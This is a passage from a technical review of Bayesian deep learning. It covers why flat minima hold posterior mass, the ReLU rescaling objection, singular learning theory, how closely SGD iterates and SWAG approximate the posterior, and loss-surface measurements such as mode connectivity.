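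Wilson and Izmailov extend this reasoning to prediction. They argue that solutions with high posterior density may generalise poorly, but the solutions that generalise well have the greatest posterior mass, so the Bayesian model average automatically favours them. This argument combines the claim that flat regions hold most of the mass with the claim that flat regions generalise well. Much of the dispute about flat minima comes from treating these two claims as one.

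### The rescaling objection

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that the flatness of a solution can change without changing what the network computes. The argument uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling a unit's input doubles its output. Multiplying all the weights of one layer by a positive number $\alpha$ and dividing those of the next layer by $\alpha$ therefore leaves every prediction the same.

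The smallest case has one hidden unit and two weights, with output $w_2 \max(0, w_1 x)$. Give it one training example, $x = 1$ with target 1, and the squared loss $\tfrac12(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$ for positive weights. Every point on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$ fits perfectly and computes the same function. The Hessian of the loss at such a point is

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & 1 \\ 1 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

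with eigenvalues 0 along the curve and $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ across it. The last column of the table gives the density of a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.2, relative to the point (1, 1).

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Curvature across the curve | Relative prior density |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (0.5, 2) | 4.25 | $6 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| (0.1, 10) | 100.01 | $10^{-532}$ |

The first two columns show the objection, which is that one can make the largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large by choosing $\alpha$. Disregarding a few sharp directions would not help, because in deeper networks Dinh and colleagues can make most of the nonzero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, provided the nonzero eigenvalues greatly outnumber the weights in the smallest layer.

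Volume is no more reliable than curvature as a measure of flatness. Rescaling multiplies the volume of a small region by $\alpha^{n_1 - n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. A network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs has 627,200 weights in its first layer and 8,000 in its second, ignoring biases. Scaling the first layer up by 0.1% would multiply the region's volume by more than $10^{268}$. Even when the layers are of equal size, the low-loss region around any such minimum contains infinitely many non-overlapping rescaled copies of a small box, so its volume is infinite and all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

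### Replies to the objection

A Gaussian prior breaks the symmetry, as the last column of the table shows. The copies have the same likelihood but different posterior densities, because weight decay penalises the large weight in a lopsided pair. The sharp copy at (0.1, 10) is a valid solution, but it contributes almost nothing to the posterior.

The copies also belong to one connected valley, whose mass is an integral over all of them. The valley is about seven times narrower at (0.1, 10) than at (1, 1), but each doubling of the scale covers a proportionally longer stretch of the curve there, so every doubling adds the same area. Without a prior the total is infinite, as Dinh and colleagues proved. With the Gaussian prior it is finite, and about 95% of it belongs to copies with $w_1$ between roughly 0.82 and 1.22, if the data hold the product close to 1. Since (1, 1) and (0.1, 10) are in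 the same region, which of them is flatter doesn't affect how much mass the region has.

When the layers differ in size, most of the posterior mass among copies of one function lies away from the copy with the smallest penalty, and so away from the minimum of the regularised loss. The growth in volume shifts the mass towards larger weights in the larger layer. The mass peaks where the squared length of the first layer exceeds that of the second by $(n_1 - n_2)\sigma^2$, which is about 24,800 for the digit network with $\sigma = 0.2$.

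Dinh and colleagues also point out that describing the same solutions in different coordinates can make any given minimum look flat or sharp. Smith and Le reply that the prior must change along with the coordinates, since otherwise the model has changed. When the prior is transformed too, the evidence stays the same, because probability mass does not depend on the choice of coordinates.

Their reply holds for the exact mass, but they concede that the Laplace estimate can still change with the parameterization. For example, a posterior proportional to $s e^{-s}$ for a positive quantity $s$ has a total area of exactly 1, but the Laplace estimate of that area is 0.92 in terms of $s$ and 0.96 in terms of $\log s$. With a million such quantities, the discrepancy could be enormous.

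Wilson and Izmailov answer differently. They accept that rescaling can produce flat regions that generalise poorly, but dismiss the networks in such a region as redundant because they compute similar functions. They argue that useful flat regions contain many networks that perform well and make different predictions. But redundant networks still affect the posterior average, because a function's share of that average is the total mass of all the weight settings that compute it. A large region of networks that compute the same function therefore gives that function's prediction more influence, even though it adds no variety.

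### Zero curvature and singular learning theory

The two-weight example also breaks the Laplace formula. One eigenvalue of its Hessian is zero, so the determinant is zero and the estimated mass is infinite. A Gaussian prior adds $1/\sigma^2$ to every eigenvalue, or 25 when $\sigma = 0.2$, which makes the estimate finite. But the formula then assumes that the loss stays quadratic over a distance about as large as the prior's width, which is often false in a curved valley. Eigenvalues can also be negative away from an exact minimum. Smith and Le propose counting only eigenvalues at least as large as the prior's curvature, which is a reasonable fix, although it has no derivation.

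The trouble is that a zero second derivative says too little about the shape of the loss. Suppose a single weight has the loss $w^4$. Its curvature at zero is zero, and the Laplace estimate diverges. The correct integral is

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-n w^4}\,dw \approx 1.81\, n^{-1/4},$$

or about 0.12 for $n = 50{,}000$. The loss $w^2$ gives $\sqrt{\pi/n}$, or about 0.008. The flatter minimum does have more mass, by a factor of 15, and the factor grows with the amount of data.

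Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, generalises this calculation. It does not ask for the curvature at the minimum, but for how fast the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume in which the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. For small $\varepsilon$,

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\ell}\,\bigl(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\bigr)^{q-1},$$

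where $c$ is a constant, $\ell$ is the learning coefficient and $q$ is a whole number, usually 1 in simple cases. An ordinary quadratic direction contributes $\tfrac12$ to $\ell$, a direction in which the loss grows like $w^4$ contributes $\tfrac14$, and an exactly flat direction contributes 0. When no direction is degenerate, $\ell = d/2$. Edmund Lau and colleagues defined a local learning coefficient, which applies this scaling to the neighbourhood of one trained solution.

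For a basin with minimum loss $L(\hat w)$, the theory gives

$$-\log Z \approx n L(\hat w) + \ell \log n - (q-1)\log\log n ,$$

apart from terms that stay bounded as $n$ grows. The first term rewards fit and the second rewards degeneracy. If two basins fit equally well but one has a learning coefficient lower by 10, then at $n = 50{,}000$ it gains a factor of about $50{,}000^{10}$, or $10^{47}$. The other basin could make up for that with a loss lower by about 0.002. Smooth changes of coordinates leave $\ell$ unchanged, so this notion of flatness survives the rescaling objection.

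Curvature still matters when two basins have the same learning coefficient. Basins A and B in the earlier example are both ordinary quadratic bowls with the same coefficient, and the factor of $0.8^{100}$ that separates them is part of the constant $c$. The theory describes the limit of infinite data. With a fixed data set and millions of weights, the terms it leaves out can still determine which basin holds more mass.

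### Sharpness measured with the Fisher matrix

Another way to meet the objection is to measure curvature on a scale that the network itself supplies. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, use the Fisher information matrix $G$, which describes how quickly the predicted probabilities change as the weights move. They define sharpness as

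$$S_R = \operatorname{tr}\bigl(G^{-1}\,\nabla^2 L\bigr).$$

A change of coordinates with Jacobian $J$ turns both $G$ and the Hessian at a minimum into $J^{-\top}(\cdot)J^{-1}$. The factors of $J$ cancel in the trace, so $S_R$ stays the same. In effect, $S_R$ measures how much the loss rises for a given change in the predictions.

The proof requires $G$ to be invertible, which Ahmed and colleagues assume. In a ReLU network it is not, because the predictions do not change along a rescaling valley. Dinh and colleagues had already noted that this makes the metric singular. In their experiments, Ahmed and colleagues add a small constant to $G$ and use only its diagonal, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate is only approximately invariant.

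Ahmed and colleagues use the invariant measure to study how SGD distributes its weights over basins, which is a different question from how much posterior mass each basin holds. They still use the same Gaussian integral as the Laplace estimate. They write the mass of a basin as proportional to $\sqrt{\det G/\det \nabla^2 L}$, then concede that the integral depends only on the Hessian and that they inserted $G$ afterwards. Dropping the factor $\sqrt{\det G}$ is harmless only if it is equal in the basins being compared. Their formula would give the correct posterior mass under the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to $\sqrt{\det G}$. SWAG's posterior has a Gaussian prior, so the ordinary Hessian is still the right one to use.

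The new measure changed the ranking very little. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased $S_R$ from 388 to 71,656 and the ordinary trace of the Hessian from 0.8 to 143.7, a similar factor in both cases. Test accuracy fell from 98.5% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, lower $S_R$ did not always come with higher accuracy. The highest of four learning rates gave the lowest $S_R$ but also the worst accuracy, 60.9%, which the paper attributes to unstable training. The paper's bound on the generalisation gap does not support a link between flatness and accuracy either, because it has $S_R$ in a denominator and so becomes smaller as sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what the paper concludes from it.

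### More mass does not imply better generalisation

Dinh and colleagues objected to the claim that flat minima generalise better to new data. The claim that flat basins hold more posterior mass concerns only the training data and the prior, so it can be true even if the posterior predicts badly.

An experiment by Smith and Le supports the Occam factor as a guide to generalisation. They trained a logistic regression with 785 parameters on 800 images of the digits 0 and 1. With random labels, the model could memorise the training set, but its Bayesian evidence was lower than that of random guessing at every regularisation strength. With correct labels, its evidence was higher than that of guessing over a range of strengths, and peaked at the strength that minimised the test loss. But the loss of a logistic regression has only one basin, so the experiment compares models with different priors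 and labels rather than basins of one posterior.

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, give a simple case in which sharpness is unrelated to poor generalisation. They trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed, under two measures designed to be insensitive to rescaling. A narrower gap requires a more precisely placed boundary, so the weights can vary less.

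On CIFAR-10, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that an 18-layer image network trained without regularisation was flatter on two measures than the regularised versions, but less accurate. Its test accuracy was 72.0%, against 88.6% for the network trained with data augmentation, which was about 80 to 120 times sharper on those measures. This evidence is weaker than the figures suggest because part of the unregularised network's flatness may reflect overconfidence rather than a simpler solution. The network fitted its training set perfectly, and the cross-entropy loss flattens out as predictions approach certainty.

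Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) separate the two claims most directly in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They estimated basin volumes and found that the solutions with the best predictions did not have the most volume. When they measured volume using the loss on a small subset of MNIST, networks trained on that subset had larger basins than networks trained on much more data, but generalised far worse. In modular arithmetic, longer training made the basin smaller while test accuracy rose sharply.

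This is consistent with Bayesian model averaging. If the large basin has most of the mass under the prior, the posterior given 60 images should favour it, however well a rarer solution would do on the other 59,940. Fan and colleagues point out that many small basins can together hold more mass than one large basin. A million basins, each with a thousandth of the large basin's mass, would together hold a thousand times as much. Flatness can rank individual basins, but a type of solution that occurs in many sharp basins may still dominate the posterior.

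## Theory: whether SGD iterates spread out like the posterior

The mass of a basin depends on its width in every direction, and SWAG estimates these widths from the scatter of the SGD iterates rather than from the curvature of the loss. That scatter comes from batch noise, whereas the posterior has width because the data don't fully determine the weights, so the two widths agree only under particular conditions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) derives these conditions.

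### The stationary covariance

Near a minimum, the slope pulls the weights back while the batch noise pushes them away. At a constant learning rate the two effects eventually balance, and the distribution of the iterates stops changing. SWAG tries to estimate the covariance $\Sigma$ of this stationary distribution. Mandt and colleagues make four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian with covariance $C/B$, where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the covariance of the gradients of single examples.
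- $C$ is constant over the region that the iterates visit.
- The learning rate $\eta$ is small enough to treat SGD as continuous motion.
- The loss is quadratic in that region and curves upwards in every direction.

Take a single direction with curvature $h$ and noise variance $c$, and put the minimum at zero. One step of SGD gives

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,w_t + \eta\,\xi_t ,$$

where the noise $\xi_t$ has variance $c/B$. The noise is independent of the current position, so the variances add. Once the variance $s$ has settled, it satisfies $s = (1-\eta h)^2 s + \eta^2 c/B$, which gives

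$$s = \frac{\eta\, c}{B\,h\,(2-\eta h)} \approx \frac{\eta\, c}{2Bh}.$$

The posterior variance in the same direction is $1/(nh)$ for $n$ training examples. Both variances fall as $1/h$ if $c$ is the same in every direction, and they are equal if $\eta = 2B/(nc)$.

For many directions, let $H$ be the Hessian of the mean loss, so that the posterior covariance is $H^{-1}/n$. *Exact information accounting for SGD methods* (2026) gives the exact equation for discrete steps, which in the present notation is $\Sigma = (I-\eta H)\,\Sigma\,(I-\eta H)^{\top} + \eta^2 C/B$. For small steps it reduces to the equation of Mandt and colleagues:

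$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{B}\,C .$$

Substituting $\Sigma = H^{-1}/n$ turns the left side into $2I/n$. The scatter therefore matches the posterior only if $C$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction. The learning rate is a single number, so tuning it can change the scale of the scatter but not its shape.

When $C$ has another form, Mandt and colleagues choose the rate that minimises the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions, from the scatter to the posterior:

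$$\eta^* = \frac{2B}{n}\,\frac{d}{\operatorname{tr} C},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. They also prove that replacing the learning rate with a matrix proportional to $C^{-1}$ gives the exact posterior. The difference was large even in a linear regression on protein data with eight features. The divergence was 1,000.9 with the best single rate and 1.8 with the full matrix. On wine ratings, with 11 features, it fell from 18.7 to 0.7. The theory's predictions of the scatter were accurate in these regressions, so the fault lies in the shape that ordinary SGD produces. For a network, the matrix would need an entry for every pair of weights.

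### A worked example with two directions

Let $H = \operatorname{diag}(1, 25)$, with $n = 10{,}000$ examples, batches of $B = 10$ and a learning rate of 0.002. The posterior standard deviations are $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$ in the flat direction and $1/\sqrt{250{,}000} = 0.002$ in the sharp one.

| Distribution | Flat direction ($h=1$) | Sharp direction ($h=25$) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.01 | 0.002 |
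| SGD, $C = I$, $\eta = 0.002$ | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| SGD, $C = H$, $\eta = 0.002$ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SGD, $C = H$, $\eta = \eta^* \approx 0.00015$ | 0.0028 | 0.0028 |

If $C = I$, SGD reproduces the posterior. If $C = H$, the noise is 25 times stronger in the sharp direction, which exactly cancels the stronger pull back to the minimum. The variance is then $\eta/(2B) = 0.0001$ in both directions, and the scatter of the SGD iterates is five times too wide in the sharp one. The optimal learning rate reduces this error to 1.4 times too wide, but makes the scatter 3.6 times too narrow in the flat direction.

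### Gradient noise near a good fit

Of the two cases, $C = H$ is the usual approximation for a network that fits well. Both matrices equal the Fisher information matrix if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the model is correct, and the weights are the true ones. No trained network meets these conditions exactly. Kühn and Rosenow (2023) review the evidence in *Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They note that in theory even a slight gap between predictions and labels can break the equality, but that the two matrices were closely aligned near a minimum in measurements on image networks.

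Ahmed and colleagues tested a related assumption, that the noise covariance equals the Fisher matrix times $\eta/B$. The two matrices were close to proportional in every configuration they tried, but the predicted constant was wrong. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) derives the noise covariance from the way SGD draws its batches. Earlier diffusion models had postulated this covariance or estimated it from the iterates.

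For regression with a squared loss, *TPV* (2025) finds that the total gradient noise is proportional to the total curvature, with a factor that depends on the variance of the residuals (the errors left on the training set). This is a further problem for SWAG because, as a network approaches a perfect fit to its training set, the residuals and the gradient noise vanish and the iterates stop scattering, while the posterior for a fixed level of label noise keeps its width.

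If $C$ is proportional to $H$, the small-step theory predicts a round cloud of iterates whatever the shape of the basin. A Gaussian fitted to such a cloud would contain no information about which directions are flat.

### Averages of iterates

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied the average of the iterates instead of the single iterates. For a strongly convex loss, a fixed number of weights and a suitably decaying learning rate, the average of $t$ steps has covariance

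$$\frac{1}{t}\,H^{-1} C\, H^{-1},$$

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. It describes how much the estimate would vary with fresh data. If $C = H$, it reduces to $H^{-1}/t$, which after one pass through the data is the posterior covariance. If $C = I$, it gives 0.01 and 0.0004 in the worked example, five times too narrow in the sharp direction. Single iterates and averages therefore need opposite conditions: the former match the posterior when the noise is equal in all directions, the latter when it follows the curvature.

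Mandt and colleagues turn this into a sampler that averages the iterates of one epoch at a constant learning rate and counts each average as one draw. In the worked example with $C = H$ and independently drawn batches, their formula gives standard deviations of 0.0075 and 0.0020, much closer to the posterior than those of single iterates. The remaining error is in the flat direction, because one epoch is too short for the weights to explore it. They show that the method needs $n/B$ to be large compared with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, which will not hold for a network with almost flat directions.

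Maddox and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues' result when they describe SWAG as a sample-based Laplace approximation. The justification is weak because SWAG stores single iterates at a high learning rate, while Chen and colleagues estimate the sandwich covariance from the means of long batches of consecutive iterates. They use long batches because neighbouring iterates are strongly correlated, and lengthen them as the learning rate decays. Maddox and colleagues tried estimators of this kind and saw no improvement.

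Recent theory also covers constant learning rates, but not in the way SWAG would need. *Strong Gaussian Approximation of Constant Learning Rate SGD* (2026) proves that estimates of $H$ and $C$ made during the run converge to the right values, provided the learning rate tends to zero as the run gets longer. It computes these estimates from gradients and second derivatives, whereas SWAG relies on the scatter of the weights.

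### Tests on deep networks

Maddox and colleagues tested the assumptions of Mandt and colleagues on two image networks, VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, trained on CIFAR-100. They found partial support for the assumption that $C$ is constant. The trace of $C$ changed a good deal over a whole training run but was nearly constant while SWAG was collecting iterates. They point out that a constant trace does not show that the individual entries of $C$ are constant.

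The formula for $\eta^*$, corrected for momentum, failed because it gave learning rates between about 1 and 4, at least ten times the 0.1 or 0.01 that people use. In the quadratic theory, the ratio of SGD's variance to the posterior variance, averaged over all directions, equals $\eta/\eta^*$. At a rate of 0.1, SGD's variance would therefore be 10 to 40 times too small on average, though it may still be too large in the sharpest directions. Maddox and colleagues suspect that $C$ lacks full rank, because a network has far more weights than the noise has directions. They suggest replacing $d$ in the formula with the number of directions that do receive noise, which would lower the predicted rate. This would correct the rate, but SGD would still have no scatter in the directions without noise.

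The assumption of a quadratic bowl also failed. At the end of training, the Hessian of the PreResNet-164 had eigenvalues from −272 to 3,580. In a direction of negative curvature, SGD under the quadratic model moves away from the solution ever faster, so neither a stationary variance nor a Gaussian posterior variance exists. With momentum 0.9 and learning rate $\eta$, SGD under this model is stable only for curvatures below $3.8/\eta$, or 380 at a collection rate of 0.01. If the largest reported eigenvalue refers to the mean loss, SGD could not stay near this solution at that rate and would have to move to a flatter part of the basin first.

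These failures remove the proof that SWAG's Gaussian matches the posterior, but they do not show how large the mismatch is. Maddox and colleagues found that the loss is wider along directions in which SWAG has more variance, which would not happen if the iterates spread equally in every direction.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

In the stationary equation, $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\eta/B$, so doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles every variance. The posterior variance depends instead on the amount of data. Doubling the number of examples halves it but leaves the variance of the SGD iterates about the same, unless the user also halves $\eta$.

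Momentum has a similar effect. If each step carries over a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one, Mandt and colleagues find

$$H\Sigma + \Sigma H = \frac{\eta}{(1-\beta)\,B}\,C .$$

The usual value $\beta = 0.9$ therefore multiplies the covariance by ten without changing its shape. Maddox and colleagues illustrated this with the function $(x+y)^2 + 0.05(x-y)^2$, whose curvature is 20 times larger in one direction than in the other. They used equal noise in both directions, the one kind of noise for which the theory predicts a match, and the SGD iterates settled into a Gaussian of the correct shape. Adding momentum changed only its size.

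*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026), a study of automatic sleep scoring, compared several collection rates for each network and used the chosen one for both SWA and SWAG. If the covariance has the wrong shape, neither this tuning nor the factor by which SWAG shrinks the covariance can correct it, because each rescales all directions together.

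Very small data sets cause another kind of failure. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) reports that SGD then wanders instead of staying near a minimum, which inflates SWAG's variance. With 30 synthetic examples, only 29 of 50 runs produced a usable result, while all 50 did with 200 examples. But the posterior should also be wide with so few examples, so a large variance alone doesn't prove that the iterates spread out differently from the posterior.

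### Sampling without replacement

The derivation above treats batches as independent draws, but ordinary training shuffles the data and uses each example once per epoch. If the weights barely move, the gradient errors of one epoch then sum to zero, so an error in one direction tends to be followed by errors in the opposite direction. Kühn and Rosenow calculated the consequences for a quadratic loss. Above a crossover curvature of

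$$h_{\text{cross}} = \frac{3(1-\beta)B}{\eta\, n},$$

the earlier results still hold. Below it the cancellation reduces the scatter, and if $C$ is proportional to $H$, the variance is proportional to the curvature. A flatter direction then has less scatter, although the posterior is wider there.

They tested this on LeNet, an image network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. After 100 epochs they recorded 20,000 further steps and measured the variance along the 5,000 sharpest directions. Below the crossover, at a curvature of about 0.43, the variance grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. They had to subtract a steady drift of the weights to see this, because the drift continued after the loss had levelled off. SWAG does not subtract any drift, so its covariance includes this movement as well as the noise.

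Saving the weights exactly at the end of each epoch, as SWAG usually does, strengthens the effect, because the errors of a whole epoch have just cancelled. For SGD without momentum on a quadratic loss, the variance of such a snapshot is the earlier value multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{2}{x}\tanh\frac{x}{2}, \qquad x = \frac{\eta h n}{B}.$$

In the worked example with $C = H$, $x$ is 2 in the flat direction and 50 in the sharp one. The standard deviations become 0.0049 and 0.0098, compared with 0.01 and 0.002 for the posterior. SWAG's approximation would then be wider in the sharp direction than in the flat one.

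Experiments had already found such a reversal, which *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) called the inverse variance-flatness relation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) gives it as $\sigma^2 \sim F^{-4}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the SGD variance along a direction and $F$ is the distance along it between the two points where the loss reaches $e$ times its minimum. If one direction in a quadratic bowl is twice as wide as another, its posterior variance should be four times as large, but by this relation its SGD variance is one sixteenth as large.

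The exponent is doubtful. The experiments chose directions by principal component analysis of the trajectory, which Kühn and Rosenow argue creates large artefacts in finite runs. They measured along Hessian eigenvectors instead and still found less variance in flatter directions, but only below the crossover. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) derives an inverse relation between variance and flatness for networks without nonlinear units. It also finds that, even with one layer, the variance differs across directions unless there are far more data points than weights.

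### Directions with almost no curvature

Along a direction with curvature $h$, the weights take about $1/(\eta h)$ steps to lose their dependence on their earlier position. In the worked example, that is 500 steps, or half an epoch, for the flat direction. A direction with curvature 0.001 would need 500,000 steps, or 500 epochs, but SWAG typically collects iterates for only 140 epochs, so the variance it records in such a direction depends on how long it collects.

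*Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) analyses this case without approximating SGD as continuous motion. It assumes that batches are independent and that the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature. In sharp directions, the variance levels off at a value proportional to the learning rate and independent of the curvature. In nearly flat directions, it keeps growing with the number of steps, so there is no stationary distribution for SWAG to estimate.

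They tested the first prediction on a small language model with 6.6 million weights. They started 50 separate SGD runs from one trained solution and measured the spread between them along the 20 sharpest directions. The variance was about the same in all 20 and rose in proportion to the learning rate. A constant fitted at a learning rate of 0.001 also predicted the results at 0.005 and 0.01, while the continuous approximation increasingly underestimated the variance. The evidence for flat directions comes from a much smaller model, for which they could compute the exact Hessian.

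Kühn and Rosenow find that variance is suppressed in flat directions, while Ignashin and colleagues find unlimited spreading. The results are compatible because only Kühn and Rosenow reuse each example once per epoch. Real SWAG runs are closer to Kühn and Rosenow's setting, with the drift added. Both analyses give the same variance in all sharp directions, whereas the posterior variance should fall as $1/h$.

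Matching the posterior's spread is even harder along exactly flat directions. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD can get stuck along a degenerate direction, where a Bayesian learner would not. The posterior spreads along such a direction as far as the prior allows.

### Variance in random directions

The number of stored iterates also limits SWAG's low-rank covariance. In a network with 36.5 million weights, SWAG's 20 stored deviations span at most 20 dimensions, and a random direction has on average only $20/36{,}500{,}000$ of its squared length in that subspace. If the low-rank covariance has a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 20 directions, its standard deviation along a random direction is about 0.0007.

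If the stored vectors were exact, independent draws from the posterior, their low-rank sample covariance would have the right variance along a random direction on average, but only because it greatly exaggerated the variance within its own subspace. When the posterior is wide in millions of directions, a covariance of rank 20 cannot be right both within its subspace and along random directions. Maddox and colleagues argue that SWAG's scale is about right along the path of SGD. If so, SWAG must underestimate the variance in random directions, as they say they expect.

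The diagonal part of SWAG's covariance has full rank, but it doesn't add the missing variance. It redistributes the trajectory's total variance over the individual weights, so the average variance along a random direction stays the same. Maddox and colleagues also cite evidence that SGD moves mainly within the subspace of the largest Hessian eigenvalues. SWAG would then put most of its variance in the directions where the posterior is narrowest, and very little in the far more numerous flat directions that account for most of the posterior's spread.

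## Measurements of the loss surface

Researchers have tested these ideas by evaluating the loss at many chosen weight settings. The main studies date from 2018 and 2019 and use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each. Later work has mostly confirmed the observations but changed their interpretation.

### Width around the SWA solution

Izmailov and colleagues trained a 164-layer residual network (PreResNet-164) on CIFAR-100 with ordinary SGD and with SWA. They then moved the weights away from each solution along ten random directions and recorded the regularised training loss and the test error. The SGD solution had a slightly lower training loss, but its loss and error rose sooner as the weights moved away. The weights had to move much farther from the SWA solution to raise the error by the same amount.

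Moving away from the SGD solution in every random direction raised the test error, but moving towards the SWA solution lowered it by about 1.5 percentage points. Izmailov and colleagues therefore also measured the loss along the line joining the two solutions, for this network and for VGG-16. On that line, the SGD solution is near the edge of a wide low-loss region, just before the loss rises steeply, while the SWA solution is well inside the region. Training loss and test error are lowest at different points on the line.

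*Asymmetric Valleys* (2019) explains why averaging SGD's weights gives a point on the gentle side of an asymmetric valley. SGD bounces between the two sides but spends more steps on the gentle one, where the slopes are small.

The test gains were consistent. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Data and network | SGD | SWA, same number of epochs | SWA, 50% more epochs |
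|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 72.55 | 73.91 | 74.27 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 78.49 | 79.77 | 80.35 |
| CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 80.82 | 81.46 | 82.15 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.25 | 93.59 | 93.64 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 95.28 | 95.56 | 95.83 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 96.18 | 96.45 | 96.79 |

On ImageNet, ten extra epochs of SWA added 0.6 to 0.8 points to three pretrained networks.

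These gains fit the explanation that SWA finds a wider region, but they don't prove it. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) cites an argument that SWA may improve generalisation whatever the shape of the loss. The width comparison also has a weakness. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) warns that one-dimensional plots can mislead about sharpness. In a network with batch normalisation, for example, multiplying a layer's weights by ten leaves its output unchanged but reduces the effect of a fixed-length step tenfold. If two solutions have weights of different sizes, this scaling may explain part of the difference in their apparent width.

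### The surface along SWAG's own directions

Maddox and colleagues made similar plots for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, but along the eigenvectors of SWAG's covariance with the largest eigenvalues, which are the directions in which SWAG's samples vary most. The loss was wider where SWAG had more variance. In the plane of the first two eigenvectors and in that of the third and fourth, the loss contours lined up with SWAG's ellipses. The plots were similar for PreResNet-164 on CIFAR-10 and for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100.

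SWAG-Diagonal had almost no variance in these directions. If a million weights each have variance $s^2$ and always move together, their variance along the common direction is $10^6 s^2$, but a Gaussian that treats them as independent gives only $s^2$. SWAG therefore needs its low-rank part to reproduce the path of SGD.

This is the best direct evidence that SWAG captures the shape of a basin, but it has three limits. First, the directions come from SWAG itself. SGD moved far along them while keeping a low loss, so some agreement between variance and width is almost guaranteed. Second, the plots compare shapes, not absolute widths. With 50,000 training examples, moving one posterior standard deviation along a single direction raises the mean loss by only $1/(2n) = 0.00001$, which is too small to see on a plot of a whole valley. Third, Maddox and colleagues say they cannot guarantee adequate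 variance in the other directions, which make up nearly all of the total.

Later evidence supports the third limit. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) used stochastic gradient ascent to push a network away from a minimum, let SGD bring it back, and compared the true loss with a quadratic approximation along the way. The two agreed closely, which the paper attributes to the path avoiding flat and strongly non-linear directions. A basin can therefore look Gaussian along the path of SGD without being Gaussian elsewhere.

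The correlation is also in dispute, because *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* reports the opposite, an inverse relation. Both results depend on principal components of the SGD path, so Kühn and Rosenow's objection applies to both.

### What slices cannot show

A network with a million weights has a million independent directions, and a plot shows one or two. For a random direction, a step of length $t$ raises the loss near a minimum by about

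$$\frac{t^2}{2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{tr} H}{d},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the loss and $d$ the number of weights. Random rays therefore measure the average curvature, while the mass of a basin depends on the product of the curvatures.

A basin's volume can change enormously while its average curvature barely changes. Suppose 100 of a million directions have curvature 1,000 and the rest have curvature 0.001. Halving the curvature of all the flat directions lowers the average by just 0.5%, too little to see on a plot, but multiplies the basin's volume by about $10^{150{,}500}$. Izmailov and colleagues' ten rays are good evidence that SWA has a lower average curvature, but almost no evidence about the basin's volume, which requires a different kind of measurement.

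Random slices can also miss steep directions. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) concludes that random two-dimensional slices make a function look better conditioned and less multimodal than it is, although they do not make a convex function look non-convex. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most directions around a language model are safe, but that a short step along the worst direction the researchers found destroyed every capability they evaluated.

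A slice also holds all the other directions fixed, which can make the posterior look too narrow. For example, if two directions have curvatures 1 and 100, the curvature along the diagonal between them is 50.5, so a slice along that diagonal has width 0.14, in units where the flat direction has width 1. But if the weights can vary in both directions, their spread along the diagonal is 0.71, five times as large.

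### Low-loss curves between solutions

Whether two solutions appear to share a basin can depend on which slice of the loss surface is plotted. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) plotted the loss in a plane through three independently trained networks, and each network appeared in its own isolated region of low loss. In another plane through two of the same networks, a curved valley of low loss connected them.

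They found such valleys by training a curve:

1. Train two networks from different random starts and fix them as the endpoints.
2. Join them with a curve that has one adjustable bend, which is itself a full set of weights. It begins halfway between the endpoints.
3. Pick a random point on the curve, compute the loss of the network there, and move the bend to reduce that loss.
4. Repeat until the loss is low along the whole curve.

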